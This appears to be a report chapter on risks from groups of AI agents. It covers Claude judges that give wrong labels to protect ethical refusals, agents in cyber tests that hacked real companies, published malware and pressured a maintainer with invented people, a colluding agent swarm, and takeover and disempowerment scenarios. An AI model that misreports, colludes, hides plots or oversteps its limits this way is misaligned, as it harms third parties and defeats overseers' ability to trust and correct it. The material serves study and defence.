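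Kahn describes Google DeepMind research that supports a similar objection to earlier work on self-preservation. Models in those experiments had schemed to avoid shutdown largely because their prompts stressed how important the goal was, and the scheming nearly disappeared when that language was removed. But Dawn Song, who led the Berkeley and Santa Cruz study, told Kahn that her team's prompts contained no such language. Her team also ran the file-copying scenarios in software that companies use to build real agents, and Gemini 3.1 Pro still frequently copied the weights. The artificial test software therefore probably did not cause the behaviour, although the story in the scenarios was unchanged.

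A different experiment by Lynch and colleagues provides some evidence on whether suspecting a test changes a model's behavior. Gemini 3.1 Pro played a research agent that objected to an experiment on an AI model, and it secretly interfered with the experiment in 11 of 20 runs. In 12 runs, it wrote in its reasoning that the situation might be a test. It interfered in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8. Suspicion therefore made little visible difference, but the samples are tiny, and a model can suspect a test without writing it down.

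An agent that copies weights while role-playing has still copied them. The role-play objection matters more for predicting how often this would happen in practice. Few real graders have any indication that a low score will destroy another model, so the high rates probably won't carry over to ordinary grading. It is therefore important to know how much a grader's behaviour depends on the information it has about the consequences.

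### Judges that change a label for its consequences

Lynch and colleagues tested this by keeping the material fixed and changing what they told the judge about its use. They selected 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused an operator's instruction on ethical grounds. Some operators wanted help with experiments meant to distress AI models, and others with mass surveillance. The judge had to say whether Sonnet had followed the instruction, and the correct label was always "non-compliant".

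In the standard version, the judges read in the prompt that developers would use transcripts with this label to train future models not to behave that way. Many Claude judges then gave the wrong label. A stricter definition, under which an ethical refusal explicitly counts as non-compliance, reduced wrong labels to between 6.7% and 23.3%, but several judges stopped giving a usable label.

| Judge | Wrong label with the loose definition | No usable label with the strict definition |
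|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 85.6% | 75.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 83.3% | 34.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.2% | 37.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.4% | 1.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62.2% | 47.8% |

Most of the missing labels were deliberate refusals, which Anthropic's written rules for Claude allow. Refusals are a nuisance, but the people running the tests can spot them more easily than wrong labels, which look just like correct ones.

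The judges' reasoning suggested that they were protecting behaviour they approved of, and reversing the prompt supported this. When the prompt said that developers would train models *against* transcripts labelled "compliant", Opus 4.8's rate of wrong labels fell from 74.4% to 3.3%, and Mythos Preview's fell from 85.6% to 16.7%. When the prompt left out the training consequence, Mythos Preview still gave the wrong label 27.8% of the time. Many of those errors seem to come from the vague question, because judges argued that Sonnet had complied with some higher rule by refusing.

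Lynch and colleagues also gave judges a third option, declining to label. With the loose definition, the Claude judges mostly declined, yet several still gave wrong labels, from 4.4% for Mythos Preview to 26.7% for Sonnet 4.6. Because the judges could have declined, their confident wrong answers are hard to excuse as forced.

Judges from other companies did much better, with wrong-label rates of 11.1% for GPT-5.5, 1.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 12.2% for DeepSeek V4 and 14.4% for Kimi K2.6. These rates do not rank the models by honesty, because Lynch and colleagues chose transcripts about topics that Claude models tend to treat as morally important and did not search equally hard for topics that would lead the other models to give wrong labels.

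The comparison also doesn't show whether the Claude judges were favouring a related model or acting on principle. In some of its reasoning, Opus 4.8 treated the label as something that would shape its own future versions, while elsewhere it objected only to discouraging refusals of harmful requests. Giving the same judges identical refusals by a GPT or Gemini model would help to separate these explanations.

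The easiest precaution for anyone using AI judges is to ask a narrow question without saying how the answer will be used. This won't always work, since a judge may infer its purpose from its role or the wording of the task. It also wouldn't correct a judge that favors certain answers for reasons unrelated to their use.

### Favouring familiar answers

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* lists self-preference among the known biases of AI judges, along with biases related to flattery and to an answer's length and position. Goel and colleagues found that judges also favour other models that resemble them.

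A judge's bias toward its own answers is hard to measure without an answer key, since the answer it prefers may simply be better. With a key, researchers can count how often the judge picks its own wrong answer over another model's right one.

*LLMs Judge Themselves* (2025) proposes spreading the judging across many models. Each model answers every question, then ranks all the answers, including its own, which are shown in random order without names. Hiding the names makes it harder for a model to favour its own answer, but it may still recognise its own style. If five models take part and each ranks its own answer first, the first-place votes are tied and the bias does little harm. But if three of the five are versions of the same model and all favour that family's style, the family gets three of the five first-place votes, however good the other answers are.

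*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) instead uses *peer prediction*, which scores a model by how much its answer helps a third model, the "expert", predict what another model will answer. One way to write such a score is

$$\text{score} = \log_2 \frac{P(\text{other model's answer, after reading})}{P(\text{other model's answer, before reading})}.$$

If the expert gives the other model's actual answer a 50% chance and raises this to 80% after reading the first model's answer, the first model scores about 0.68. An evasive answer that leaves the estimate at 50% scores zero, and a misleading one that lowers it to 20% scores about −1.3. The method is meant to work even when the expert is much weaker than the models it assesses, because the expert doesn't have to know the truth.

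Peer prediction depends on other models' answers being informative. If one model lies while the others are honest, its answers do little to predict theirs, so it loses points. But two models with the same blind spot predict each other's mistakes very well, so both could score highly. Peer prediction is therefore better suited to catching deception by one model than errors that many models share.

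### Anthropic's tests at Irregular

Biased judges mostly harm the people who rely on them, but in the summer of 2026, AI agents taking hacking tests harmed or targeted organisations that had no part in the tests. In such tests, which use the attacking half of the loop, an agent attacks a simulated network to find a flag, and a scorer checks whether it succeeded.

After OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 of its test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026) describes three incidents in six of those runs. All involved Irregular, a company that helps AI developers with such tests. The prompt told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. The prompt also set no limits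 on where Claude could look for the flag.

In the first incident, Claude Opus 4.7 had to attack an invented company whose name happened to match a real website's domain. In four runs, it had trouble reaching the simulated target, found the real company and broke in. It took credentials and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic considers this the most serious harm of the three incidents. In all four runs, Opus 4.7 eventually recognised that the system was real but did not stop. In two of them, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.

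In the second, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company. Mythos 5 had not known that the company existed, but it used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. Early in the run, it had reasoned that publishing the package would be "NOT okay" on the real internet. It then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers' clocks gave the year as 2026.

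In the third incident, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets online and broke into one company's application. It later noticed that the system had no connection to the exercise, concluded that it was real, and stopped.

Anthropic halted all its cyber tests on the day it began the review. It told Irregular and two of the three companies affected, neither of which had noticed the break-ins, and was still trying to reach the third. It promised to monitor test records more closely and check outside testers more strictly, and it was discussing an independent review with METR. It thinks a prompt with clear limits would probably have kept Claude off the internet.

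Anthropic calls the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' alignment (how well their aims match what people want). The false statement in the prompt largely explains how the attacks began. It explains much less about why Opus 4.7 continued after recognising that a system was real, and Anthropic itself says that Mythos 5 went further than it ideally should have, whatever it believed. The company is somewhat reassured that its newest model stopped, but there were only three models, each in a different situation, so the apparent improvement from older to newer models could easily be chance.

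### 122 runs at the UK AI Security Institute

On July 28, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) discovered a problem in its own tests. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs in which seven models attacked simulated networks to solve a hacking challenge. AISI had given the agents internet access so they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against dangerous cyber activity. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 actions outside the test, aimed at real people and organisations.

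The most serious incident involved a Mythos 5 agent that tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It invented several people and used them to press a maintainer to approve the change, but the maintainer refused. Agents also sent harmful files to real people and planted instructions intended for other AI systems. According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, AISI called the Mythos 5 incident the clearest example it had seen of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions to do so.

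Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (3%). The other five models took none in 44 runs. The runs were not independent, because later agents used accounts and material that an earlier one had left behind, which made their own misconduct easier. The 21% therefore isn't a reliable estimate of how often Mythos 5 would act this way by itself.

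The agents communicated through GitHub, the public site where programmers share code, although AISI had intended to test them separately. One agent left messages there offering to work with others on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts. The evidence shows that later agents found and used what it left, but this coordination was looser than that of the Hugging Face attackers, whose message board had assignments and teams. AISI reports that a single agent invented the people who pressed the maintainer, whereas Anderson writes that Anthropic agents coordinated while doing so.

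According to AISI's technical report, quoted in *Incident Report* (Willison, 2026), it is uncertain how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people. A faulty prompt led some agents to believe that they couldn't solve the challenge within its limits, a situation similar to the unsolvable tasks before the Hugging Face attack. But agents also went outside the test in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve it as intended, so the faulty prompt can't be the whole explanation. AISI had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people, because it had not thought models with safety training would need that instruction.

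The first alert came from general security monitoring, three days after the behaviour began. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour and worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left. It found no lasting harm, although some actions had limited effects outside the test. AISI is now restricting internet access in its cyber tests, adding monitoring that can block actions as they happen, and checking that agents can solve each task by the intended route.

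### Meta and a shared testing company

In August, Meta disclosed that one of its models had also reached the internet during a test with Irregular. CTV News' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* quotes Meta as saying that the model exploited a security flaw in another company's service, "in a manner similar to previously reported instances". Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular and said it was investigating. Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* identifies the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and reports, from an unnamed source, that it changed the victim's internal systems, which would mean the damage went beyond reading data.

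Irregular replied in Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) that the events were not "a sandbox escape or a sophisticated cyber action" and that no problems remained open. The first claim agrees with Anthropic's account, in which Claude used an open connection and basic hacking methods. That is little comfort to the victims, because a model that can break into one company through weak passwords alone can break into many others.

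The Anthropic and Meta incidents look like a common-cause failure of the testing system. Two developers with separate models and safety teams relied on the same outside company, and misconfigured tests there let both developers' models out. An outside tester gives a developer an independent opinion of its models, but developers that use the same tester are all exposed to its mistakes.

### Conflict between agents or failed enclosure

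The victims in these incidents were third parties. No agents with clashing goals fought one another, so none of the incidents was a conflict between AI systems in the sense used here. Agents did affect one another in AISI's tests, but they did so by helping each other. Anderson classes that behavior and the Hugging Face attack as unsanctioned coordination, which is closer to collusion than to conflict.

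These incidents were primarily failures of containment, because without internet access the agents could not have reached any of these organisations, whatever their goals. Access was left open by mistake at Irregular, but AISI's testers allowed it deliberately because they had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and did not reconsider soon enough as models improved.

But internet access alone doesn't make an agent attack anyone, since the agents in 112 of AISI's 122 runs had the same access and stayed within the test. *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (Schneier, 2026) calls AISI's case an example of "genie behavior", which suggests a wish granted by means nobody wanted. The label fits AISI's finding that its agents acted to complete the challenge. Anthropic also saw no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own.

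The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* gives further reason to think that better containment is only part of the answer. In May 2026, before these disclosures, METR had documented 44 incidents in which major developers' agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, including by fabricating results and trying to cover their tracks. METR wants independent investigators to be able to run the models involved, search their training data, and ideally retrain models without parts of that data to see whether the behaviour disappears. Such experiments could show how much of the problem comes from the models rather than the test conditions.

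Testers can close most of the gaps in their isolated test environments fairly quickly by cutting off internet access and checking that it is gone. Companies that deploy agents can't do this, because an agent that buys cameras, answers customers or repairs software needs outside access to do its job.

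## Whether many AI systems would check one another or combine against people

Because deployed agents need outside access, other AI systems will have to do most of the monitoring for misconduct. Researchers disagree about whether these systems would expose one another or combine against people, and both sides developed their main arguments before large groups of capable agents existed.

### Drexler's case for checks

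Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, thinks people can get trustworthy answers from AI systems they don't trust. He says the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky urged him to publish the idea around 1990, and he restates it in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025). He would divide the work as large organisations do, where the people who propose a plan usually don't approve it or audit the accounts. Some AI systems would compete to propose and criticise plans. People would choose among them, with advice from systems that compete to find problems. Specialised agents would carry out the chosen plan in small steps, and separate systems would monitor budgets and results.

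AI systems with separate jobs can still collude, so Drexler also lists six conditions that make collusion easier, each with an opposite that makes it harder. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face met most of the conditions in the first column.

| Collusion is easier when | Collusion is harder when | The Hugging Face attack |
|---|---|---|
| It needs few agents | It needs many agents | About 700 took part |
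| It works even if some refuse | One refusal ruins it | It went ahead despite a refusal |
| The agents are alike | They differ in history and aims | About 95% ran on one model |
| Any agent can reach any other | Information flows through a few narrow channels | They shared an open message board |
| They act repeatedly and see each other's actions | Each makes one decision and sees little | Many ran for days and posted results |
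| They all understand the situation | They lack that shared knowledge | They were taking the same test and compared notes |

The large number of agents was the main point in favor of Drexler's view, but it did little to prevent an attack that didn't need all of them.

Albergotti (2026), in *Humans can’t fight AI with AI*, concludes that the idea of countering rogue AI with other AI was tested in the real world here and "came up short". That is too harsh a verdict on Drexler, because nobody had assigned any of these agents to watch the others, and Anderson notes that OpenAI had deliberately switched off its monitoring systems for the tests. The attack is good evidence, though, that checks don't appear just because there are many agents.

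Having more agents can even make a plot easier. Suppose a plot needs any ten willing agents, and each agent is willing with probability 5%, independently of the others. A group of 100 has at least ten willing agents only about 3% of the time, but a group of 1,000 almost certainly does. Having more agents protects people only if a single refusal can stop the plot, for instance because every critic has to approve a plan before it goes ahead.

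Keeping agents ignorant of the wider situation makes it harder for them to plot, but it also keeps them from recognising a plot they are helping. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a hacking group it calls GTG-1002 had used Claude for espionage. As Anderson describes it, the group had Claude split the work into harmless-looking pieces and passed these to other Claude agents. This got past both the agents' refusals and Anthropic's monitoring. At least one overseer therefore has to see the whole task.

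Drexler claims only that some arrangements of AI systems can prevent collusion, so one failed arrangement doesn't refute him. But his claim is little help in predicting what companies will build. He expects commercial incentives to favor arrangements that prevent collusion, because varied critics improve answers and fixed models give stable results. Other factors make collusion harder to prevent. Instances of one model are convenient to run, companies now train agents to cooperate, and it is hard to restrict communication between agents that work on the open internet.

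### Yudkowsky's bargain without people

If one AI system secretly prepares to seize power, a rival that wants the same power might turn it in. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks *superintelligences*, AI systems far more capable than people, would not check one another this way. In *AGI Ruin*, his list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone, he argues that if humanity shared the world with 20 superintelligences with different goals, the natural outcome would be for the 20 to cooperate with each other and not with people.

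Suppose one system wants to fill the universe with paperclips and another wants to fill it with staples. Each values getting the universe at 1 and any other outcome at 0. If they expose each other, people shut both down and each gets 0. If they overthrow people together and then toss a coin for the universe, each expects 0.5, so both prefer this even though their goals conflict.

The plot stops being attractive only if the two systems have exactly opposite goals, so that whatever one gains the other loses. The coin toss is then worth 0 to both, no better than a shutdown, and even a small reward for exposing the other would make exposure the better choice. Yudkowsky doubts that anyone could give two AI systems exactly opposite goals with current methods. Critics reply that reversing an objective is mathematically easy. Developers can reward a defender whenever an attacker fails, as in the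 previous section's training loop, but training a model on a reward doesn't necessarily make that reward its only goal.

The coin toss also depends on trust, since the loser might refuse to accept the result. Yudkowsky answers that superintelligences could inspect one another's code. In his example, a system that secretly wants staples designs advanced machinery, and one that secretly wants paperclips checks the design for danger. The designer commits to giving half the universe to any checker that lets a dangerous design through. If the checker can verify this commitment, it gains by approving the design. People can't join the deal because they can't reason reliably about a superintelligence's code. In a simpler version, the designer hides the code for a new superintelligence inside the design, and the checker can see that this new system would divide the universe between the designer and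 the checker.

This would solve the commitment problem that can make agents fight, but the argument assumes that the systems want something on a large enough scale to find half the universe attractive, and that they can verify each other's promises.

Drexler denies that the first assumption holds in general. He regards intelligence as a capacity for doing tasks, which people can build without creating an entity with its own plans. A system that answers one question at a time may have no use for half the universe. This describes a model that answers isolated questions better than it describes the agents that companies now run for days, although even those agents have mostly pursued the tasks they were given.

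On the second assumption, present agents are nowhere near what Yudkowsky describes. The Hugging Face attackers signed their messages, but a signature couldn't show what the sender would do next, and GPT-5.6 Sol broke a price deal it had made in the vending-machine contest. These cases don't count against Yudkowsky, because he explicitly excludes human-level systems from his example, but they do suggest that people have some time in which checks between different AI systems could work.

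If AI systems could prove what they want, those that care about people could also find one another and cooperate, so better verification might not favour a coalition against people. This would help only if some systems do care about people, and people can tell which ones.

Yudkowsky also objects to having AI systems check one another, because systems that have to catch one another's lies must learn to think about deception and other minds, the skills he would least like a dangerous AI to have. He would rather have one system that works on a single engineering problem and never thinks about minds. Drexler's approach means accepting that risk to get overseers that can understand what they are watching.

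### How copies change the odds of secrecy

Copies of one model may not need to verify anything, because each can predict the other from its own reasoning. Drexler accepts that several copies should count as a single source of information, but he thinks people can still restrain them. For example, people could withhold a shared clock so that the copies can't synchronize their actions, or run a saved copy many times with different inputs to see whether its answers stay consistent.

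Copies also don't automatically want the same outcome. Two copies that each want to pass their own test don't share a goal in the way that two copies that both want more paperclips in the world do. The Hugging Face attackers each wanted to pass their own test and helped each other anyway, though helping often required little sacrifice.

A simple calculation shows how much likeness matters. Suppose a plot needs 100 agents, and each would report it with probability 2%. If they decide independently, the plot stays secret only when all 100 happen to keep quiet:

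$$0.98^{100} \approx 0.13.$$

If the agents all make the same decision, either all of them report the plot or none do, so it stays secret 98% of the time. Each agent is still as likely to report it as when they decide independently.

Adding a few more models helps only a little. If the 100 agents run on five models, and instances of the same model all decide alike while different models decide independently, the plot still has a $0.98^5$, or about 90%, chance of staying secret. It takes 35 independent decisions to bring that chance below 50%. Five models from different companies may not make even five independent decisions, because they often make the same mistakes.

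Agents can also be independent in some situations and alike in others. Suppose that in 90% of plots, the agents find the reason for joining so convincing that none would report it, while in the other 10%, each agent independently has a 20% chance of reporting. Each agent's average chance of reporting is still 2%, but the plot stays secret about 90% of the time, and adding a thousand more agents would not change that. The problem is the same as with the three reviewers who shared a blind spot, except that these agents share a willingness to keep quiet.

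About 700 agents took part in the Hugging Face attack, and none of them alerted a human. If each had independently had a 2% chance of doing so, the chance that all of them stayed silent would have been less than one in a million. The agents must have been alike, or their chance of reporting must have been much lower than 2%, or both. Even if they did decide independently, silence from all 700 would be surprising if each had more than about a 0.4% chance of reporting. At that rate, 100 independent agents would keep a plot secret about two-thirds of the time.

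These agents are not a fair sample, because they had already chosen to join an attack and had no obvious way to report it. Agents in other experiments have reported cheating, as the section on rules and institutions describes.

The attack came to light anyway. According to Gizmodo (2026), OpenAI's researchers reportedly learned what had happened only after Hugging Face published an account of the break-in on July 16. Victims can expose a plot that none of its participants would report, but only after it has caused damage that someone notices.

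### When reporting pays

The 2% in the calculation would not stay fixed in practice, because an agent that weighs its options has to consider what the others will do. Suppose a successful plot is worth 10 to each member and a discovered one costs each member 4. An agent that reports the plot gets 5 if people believe it and nothing if they don't. If people believe 80% of reports, reporting is worth 4. Let $q$ be the probability that the plot stays secret if this agent keeps quiet. Silence is then worth

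$$10q - 4(1-q) = 14q - 4,$$

so reporting is better whenever $q$ is below 4/7, or about 57%.

An agent that expects each of the other 99 to report independently with probability 2% puts $q$ at about 14% and reports the plot, but one that expects them all to act alike puts $q$ at 98% and stays silent. Both expectations tend to come true because each agent does what it expects the others to do. Reporting is therefore partly a coordination game, and a well-known precedent of agents reporting one another might encourage it more than a larger reward would.

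An agent also has less reason to report a plot if people may not believe it. If people believe only one report in five, reporting is worth 1, and an agent gains from it only when $q$ is below 36%. People may have good reason to doubt reports, because rewards attract false ones. Suppose one in 1,000 groups of agents is plotting, and a plot produces a report 87% of the time, as in the independent case. If 1% of innocent groups also produce a report, only about one report in twelve is true. An operator needs an easy way to check reports, such as re-running saved copies of the accused agents.

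A very large prize could outweigh all of these considerations. Suppose an agent earns 10 for reporting a plot, while a share in a successful takeover is worth 1,000. Ignoring any penalty for failure, the agent gains by joining if it sees more than a 1% chance that the plot will succeed and its partners will keep their word, so it hardly needs to verify their promises. An agent that mainly wants to finish its task would not value the share so highly, which is why much of this dispute depends on what AI systems want.

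An overseer can also fail without making a deal with the systems it oversees. The AI judges in the previous section protected other models even though nobody had offered them anything for it, so preventing collusion would not have made them honest.

### Whether a swarm could become a takeover

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, considers it strong evidence of danger. She personally thinks it was more than halfway from the cheating researchers knew of six months earlier to a full AI takeover. She said, "This might be the clearest warning shot we ever get" (Dwarkesh Podcast, *Ajeya Cotra*).

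Cotra worries most about a *rogue deployment*, a group of agents that keeps running inside an AI company without permission. Writing in late August 2026, she thought leading agents would probably be capable of setting one up within six months. She has not predicted a takeover by then, but she describes how a rogue deployment could lead to one. The group would weaken the systems meant to find it and draw in newer, more capable models as the company trained them. Meanwhile, the company would hand over more of its work to systems the group had compromised. By the time the group controlled the company's AI development, governments and armed forces might depend on those systems too.

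The July events offer some support for the early steps. Agents rebuilt their message board after OpenAI had unknowingly erased an earlier one, and a later group found and used what the attackers had left behind. Cotra also reports that agents faked actions in about 7% of the transcripts available to her and her colleagues, appearing to run one command while running another. The faked actions they saw seemed to be small tests and fairly easy to spot. The trick was aimed at an automated scorer, but it would also mislead a person reading the record.

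There is much less evidence for the later steps. The investigators did not find agents trying to control the training of future models or to survive past the test as an end in itself. Cotra says the agents were not trying hard to hide from people. Her "more than halfway" is a judgement about how far the agents' cooperation, persistence and deceit had come, and there is no scale for measuring this.

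In *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?*, Newport (2026) relays a less alarming reading, that the messages were somewhat predictable from a model reportedly tuned towards cooperation. This makes the messages easier to explain but no safer, because companies have strong commercial reasons to keep training agents to cooperate. If training is the cause, though, developers can change it. Collusion would be much harder to prevent if every capable agent discovered it independently.

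Anderson makes the broader claim that rogue swarms will tend to have more ambitious goals than the agents that form them. His argument has three parts, which he calls formation, drift and selection. He says the argument loosely follows a post by Hu and Mallen on how swarms of agents could lead indirectly to a takeover.

Group formation depends on which agents look for help. Suppose that 990 agents have modest goals and get stuck 1% of the time, while ten have very ambitious goals and get stuck 90% of the time. About ten modest agents and nine ambitious ones will then look for partners. The ambitious agents are 1% of the population but almost half of those trying to form a group.

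Goals drift within a group when agents occasionally pick up new ones. Agents with more ambitious goals have more reason to seek influence, so their goals may spread further. Selection also acts on whole groups, because anything that breaks up swarms, whether deliberate monitoring or a routine software change, will leave the best hidden and most persistent swarms in place.

Anderson concedes that the July swarm gives the argument mixed support. Its methods escalated from a request for help to an attack on an outside company, but hundreds of agents worked for days without adopting a goal more ambitious than beating a test. The agents also got stuck because many of their tasks were impossible, which isn't evidence of how ambitious their goals were. Selection is the weakest part of the argument, because a swarm can survive when its members share a persistent habit, such as leaving messages in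 a software store, even if its goals are no more ambitious than its predecessors'.

Anderson's point about sudden, shared misbehaviour has better support. A large group of models can do harm without pursuing one hidden goal in every situation, yet some arguments that current AI is safe rely on evidence that models have no such goal. If something in a shared code base or on a popular website leads one instance to misbehave, it could lead thousands to do so at the same time, as in the case where 100 agents decide alike. He therefore recommends monitoring a group with models from a different family.

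### Critch's production web

AI systems could also harm people without plotting, or even wanting, to do so. The AI researcher Andrew Critch describes several ways in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. "Multipolar" means that power is spread among many AI systems or their owners. In his main story, competition between firms does the damage:

1. Firms adopt software that can do most of a manager's job. Those that don't adopt it fall behind.
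2. The most automated firms trade mainly with one another. Between them they supply materials, energy, construction and manufacturing, so this "production web" can run without outside firms.
3. Machines and software replace the remaining workers, who receive generous payments.
4. Goods become cheap and plentiful. Regulators can't follow what the firms are doing, and courts that look for harm to consumers find none. In one version, countries with strict rules loosen them or lose business to countries without them.
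5. People realise that the firms' objectives don't include human survival, but by now they depend on the firms for basic needs and can't stop them.
6. The firms use up things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

Critch tells the story several times, changing who does what, but the ending stays the same. For example, engineers lose their jobs before managers, or banks automate instead of being bypassed. He calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that tends to reach the same result whichever agents carry out the steps. His everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, so it can be easier to change the whole group's mind than one member's.

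Competition can have this effect even if no firm changes how it operates. Suppose firms that keep people in charge grow by 3% a year, and fully automated firms grow by 20%. The automated firms' share of total output then rises from 1% to 50% in about 30 years. Persuading one of them to slow down would barely change that, because the others would take its customers.

Critics object that Critch blames competition for a failure of alignment. An AI that faithfully serves a firm's shareholders can automate, trade and produce as efficiently as any other, so competition doesn't drive the firm out of business. The AI also has no reason to destroy the air its shareholders breathe. On this view, if each AI does what its owner wants, people have little to fear from the production web.

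Owners' interests can conflict with everyone else's, which weakens this objection. Suppose a firm can earn $10 million by draining a shared water supply, which does $100 million of damage, and its shareholders bear 1% of that. An AI perfectly faithful to the shareholders would drain it, because they would gain $10 million and lose $1 million. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who helped with the idea, argues that such failures depend more on market structure than on particular firms. He would look first at monopolies, regulation and unions.

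Governments already limit this kind of damage when human-run firms cause it, and AI could help them do it better. The scenario therefore depends on the fourth step, in which regulators lose track and countries compete to loosen their rules. Critch thinks prevention probably requires both AI systems that care about human survival and markets that put less pressure on firms to automate. He offers his stories as possibilities to guard against, and no experiment has tested the later steps.

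In another of his stories, a "flash war", two countries each build a system that detects attacks and retaliates automatically. One system malfunctions and starts a war that kills everyone. In a second version, people make the final decision, but they have orders to retaliate whenever the system reports an attack, so the result is the same. Better sensors would make the accident rarer, but each side would still deter the other by threatening annihilation, so one false alarm could still cause a catastrophe.

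### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, extend the worry from markets to culture and the state. They call the process *gradual disempowerment*, and it needs neither hostile AI nor any sudden jump in AI's abilities. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. AI takes over more and more of the work and thinking that people now do in the economy, culture and government.
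2. These institutions have served people partly because they needed them. A state that lives on taxes from AI profits, for instance, has less reason to represent its citizens than one that lives on taxes from their wages.
3. The losses reinforce one another. Economic power shapes culture and political decisions, and cultural change affects what people buy and how they vote.
4. AI also gives states more influence over what people believe, which makes it harder for people to organise against the change.
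5. People's influence eventually becomes too small to win back, even though nobody ever seized power from them.

The longer version of the paper, *Gradual Disempowerment*, concludes that preventing this would take international coordination, regulation and new fundamental research. Kulveit and colleagues don't think it is enough to make each AI system follow its designers' intentions.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* disagrees, and puts these risks at about a tenth of those from misaligned AI or from a few people gaining extreme power. It argues that if AI systems do what people want, people who lose their wages can own shares, have an AI invest for them and tax the profits of automated firms. Handing decisions to such systems could even lead to better decisions, since human leaders are often selfish or incompetent. Because the process is gradual, people could also deal with problems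 as they appear.

Defenders of the argument reply that ownership is only as secure as the state that enforces it. People who live entirely on investments have no other income if they lose them, unlike workers, who can still earn a living if they lose their savings. Defenders add that formal power can outlast real power. Britain's tax authority collects revenue in the king's name, although the king has almost no say in how the government spends it. Critics answer that Parliament fought a civil war against one king and beheaded him, which looks more like an open takeover than a gradual one.

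*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) raises a different objection, that accounts like this one assume uninterrupted progress in AI. Mass unemployment or political conflict could interrupt it, and people might then have time to recover some influence. The interruption would have to come before they lost the means to use it.

The hardest disagreement is about what happens when everyone has a loyal and capable AI. In a discussion of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, a co-author imagines several small states in an arms race, each with an AI diplomat. The diplomats might negotiate an end to the arms race, or they might rush to make threats they can't withdraw, or reject a complicated deal for fear that it would weaken their side later. The co-author isn't certain which is more likely, and says it depends on whether such problems get easier or harder to solve as everyone becomes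 smarter together.

Anthropic's experiment with three agents and one program slightly supports the optimistic answer, since newer models reached a truce far more often than older ones. But those agents were instances of one model arguing over a programming language, and some of them made peace by abandoning their principals' instructions, which an agent loyal to its principal could not do.

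## Rules and institutions for groups of AI agents

Developers mostly test AI agents one at a time, checking whether each follows instructions, refuses harmful requests and lets people stop it. They then release it to work among thousands of others. But a group of agents may lack any of these properties even if every member has them.

### When agents that accept correction form a group that doesn't

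Researchers call an agent *corrigible* if it lets people correct it or shut it down. In 2017, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that an agent can have a reason of its own to be corrigible if it isn't sure what people want. Suppose an agent thinks an action is equally likely to be worth 10 or −8 to its principal. Acting immediately is worth 1 on average. If the agent waits, and the principal approves only good actions, it gets 10 half the time and 0 otherwise, for an average of 5, so it prefers to wait. This reason weakens if the principal makes mistakes. If the principal decides wrongly 45% of the time, waiting is worth only 0.95 on average, so the agent does better by acting.

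*The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) proves that the reason can also disappear when there are several agents. In an example from an earlier version of the paper, two countries each have an AI system that responds to cyberattacks. Each system can act immediately, wait for human approval, or switch itself off. The table leaves out the last option.

| | B acts | B waits |
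|---|---|---|
| **A acts** | 3, 3 | 4, 2 |
| **A waits** | 2, 4 | 6, 6 |

If B switches itself off, A gets 5 from waiting and 4 from acting, so A is corrigible when no other system is active, and the same is true of B. It is an equilibrium for both systems to wait, but also for both to act, because a system that expects the other to act gets 3 from acting and only 2 from waiting. With these payoffs, A should wait only if it thinks there is at least a one in three chance that B will wait too, and in a crisis it may not be that confident.

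This can happen without rivalry. In Agrawal and colleagues' main example, two agents work for the same firm and both want it to make money. Each controls one advertising campaign, and a manager can approve or cancel either. Each agent expects its own campaign to make a small profit and the other's to make a small loss, and both know that the manager sometimes chooses badly. If an agent waits for approval, the manager might run only the other campaign. The agent can prevent that by launching its own without permission.

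The only equilibrium is for both agents to launch, although each expects a higher profit if both wait. If both wait, the expected profits are 0.39 for the first agent and 0.40 for the second. If both launch, they are −0.10 and 0.10. The first agent gains only 0.02 by launching while the second waits, but the second agent's best reply is then to launch too.

Agrawal and colleagues also prove that corrigible agents do form a corrigible group when the combined value of their actions is the sum of the separate values. One agent's choice then adds the same amount to the value of each of the other's options, so it can't change which option is best. The campaigns in the advertising example break this condition because they share a budget, and most real agents that share a server or a market would too.

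The result is a proof about ideal reasoners that choose at the same time and can't talk to each other, not a test of language models. The advertising agents were also nearly confident enough to act without permission even when alone. The proof assumes that an agent can override the off switch. In practice, if the switch is out of the agents' reach, people don't have to rely on each agent's guess about what the others will do.

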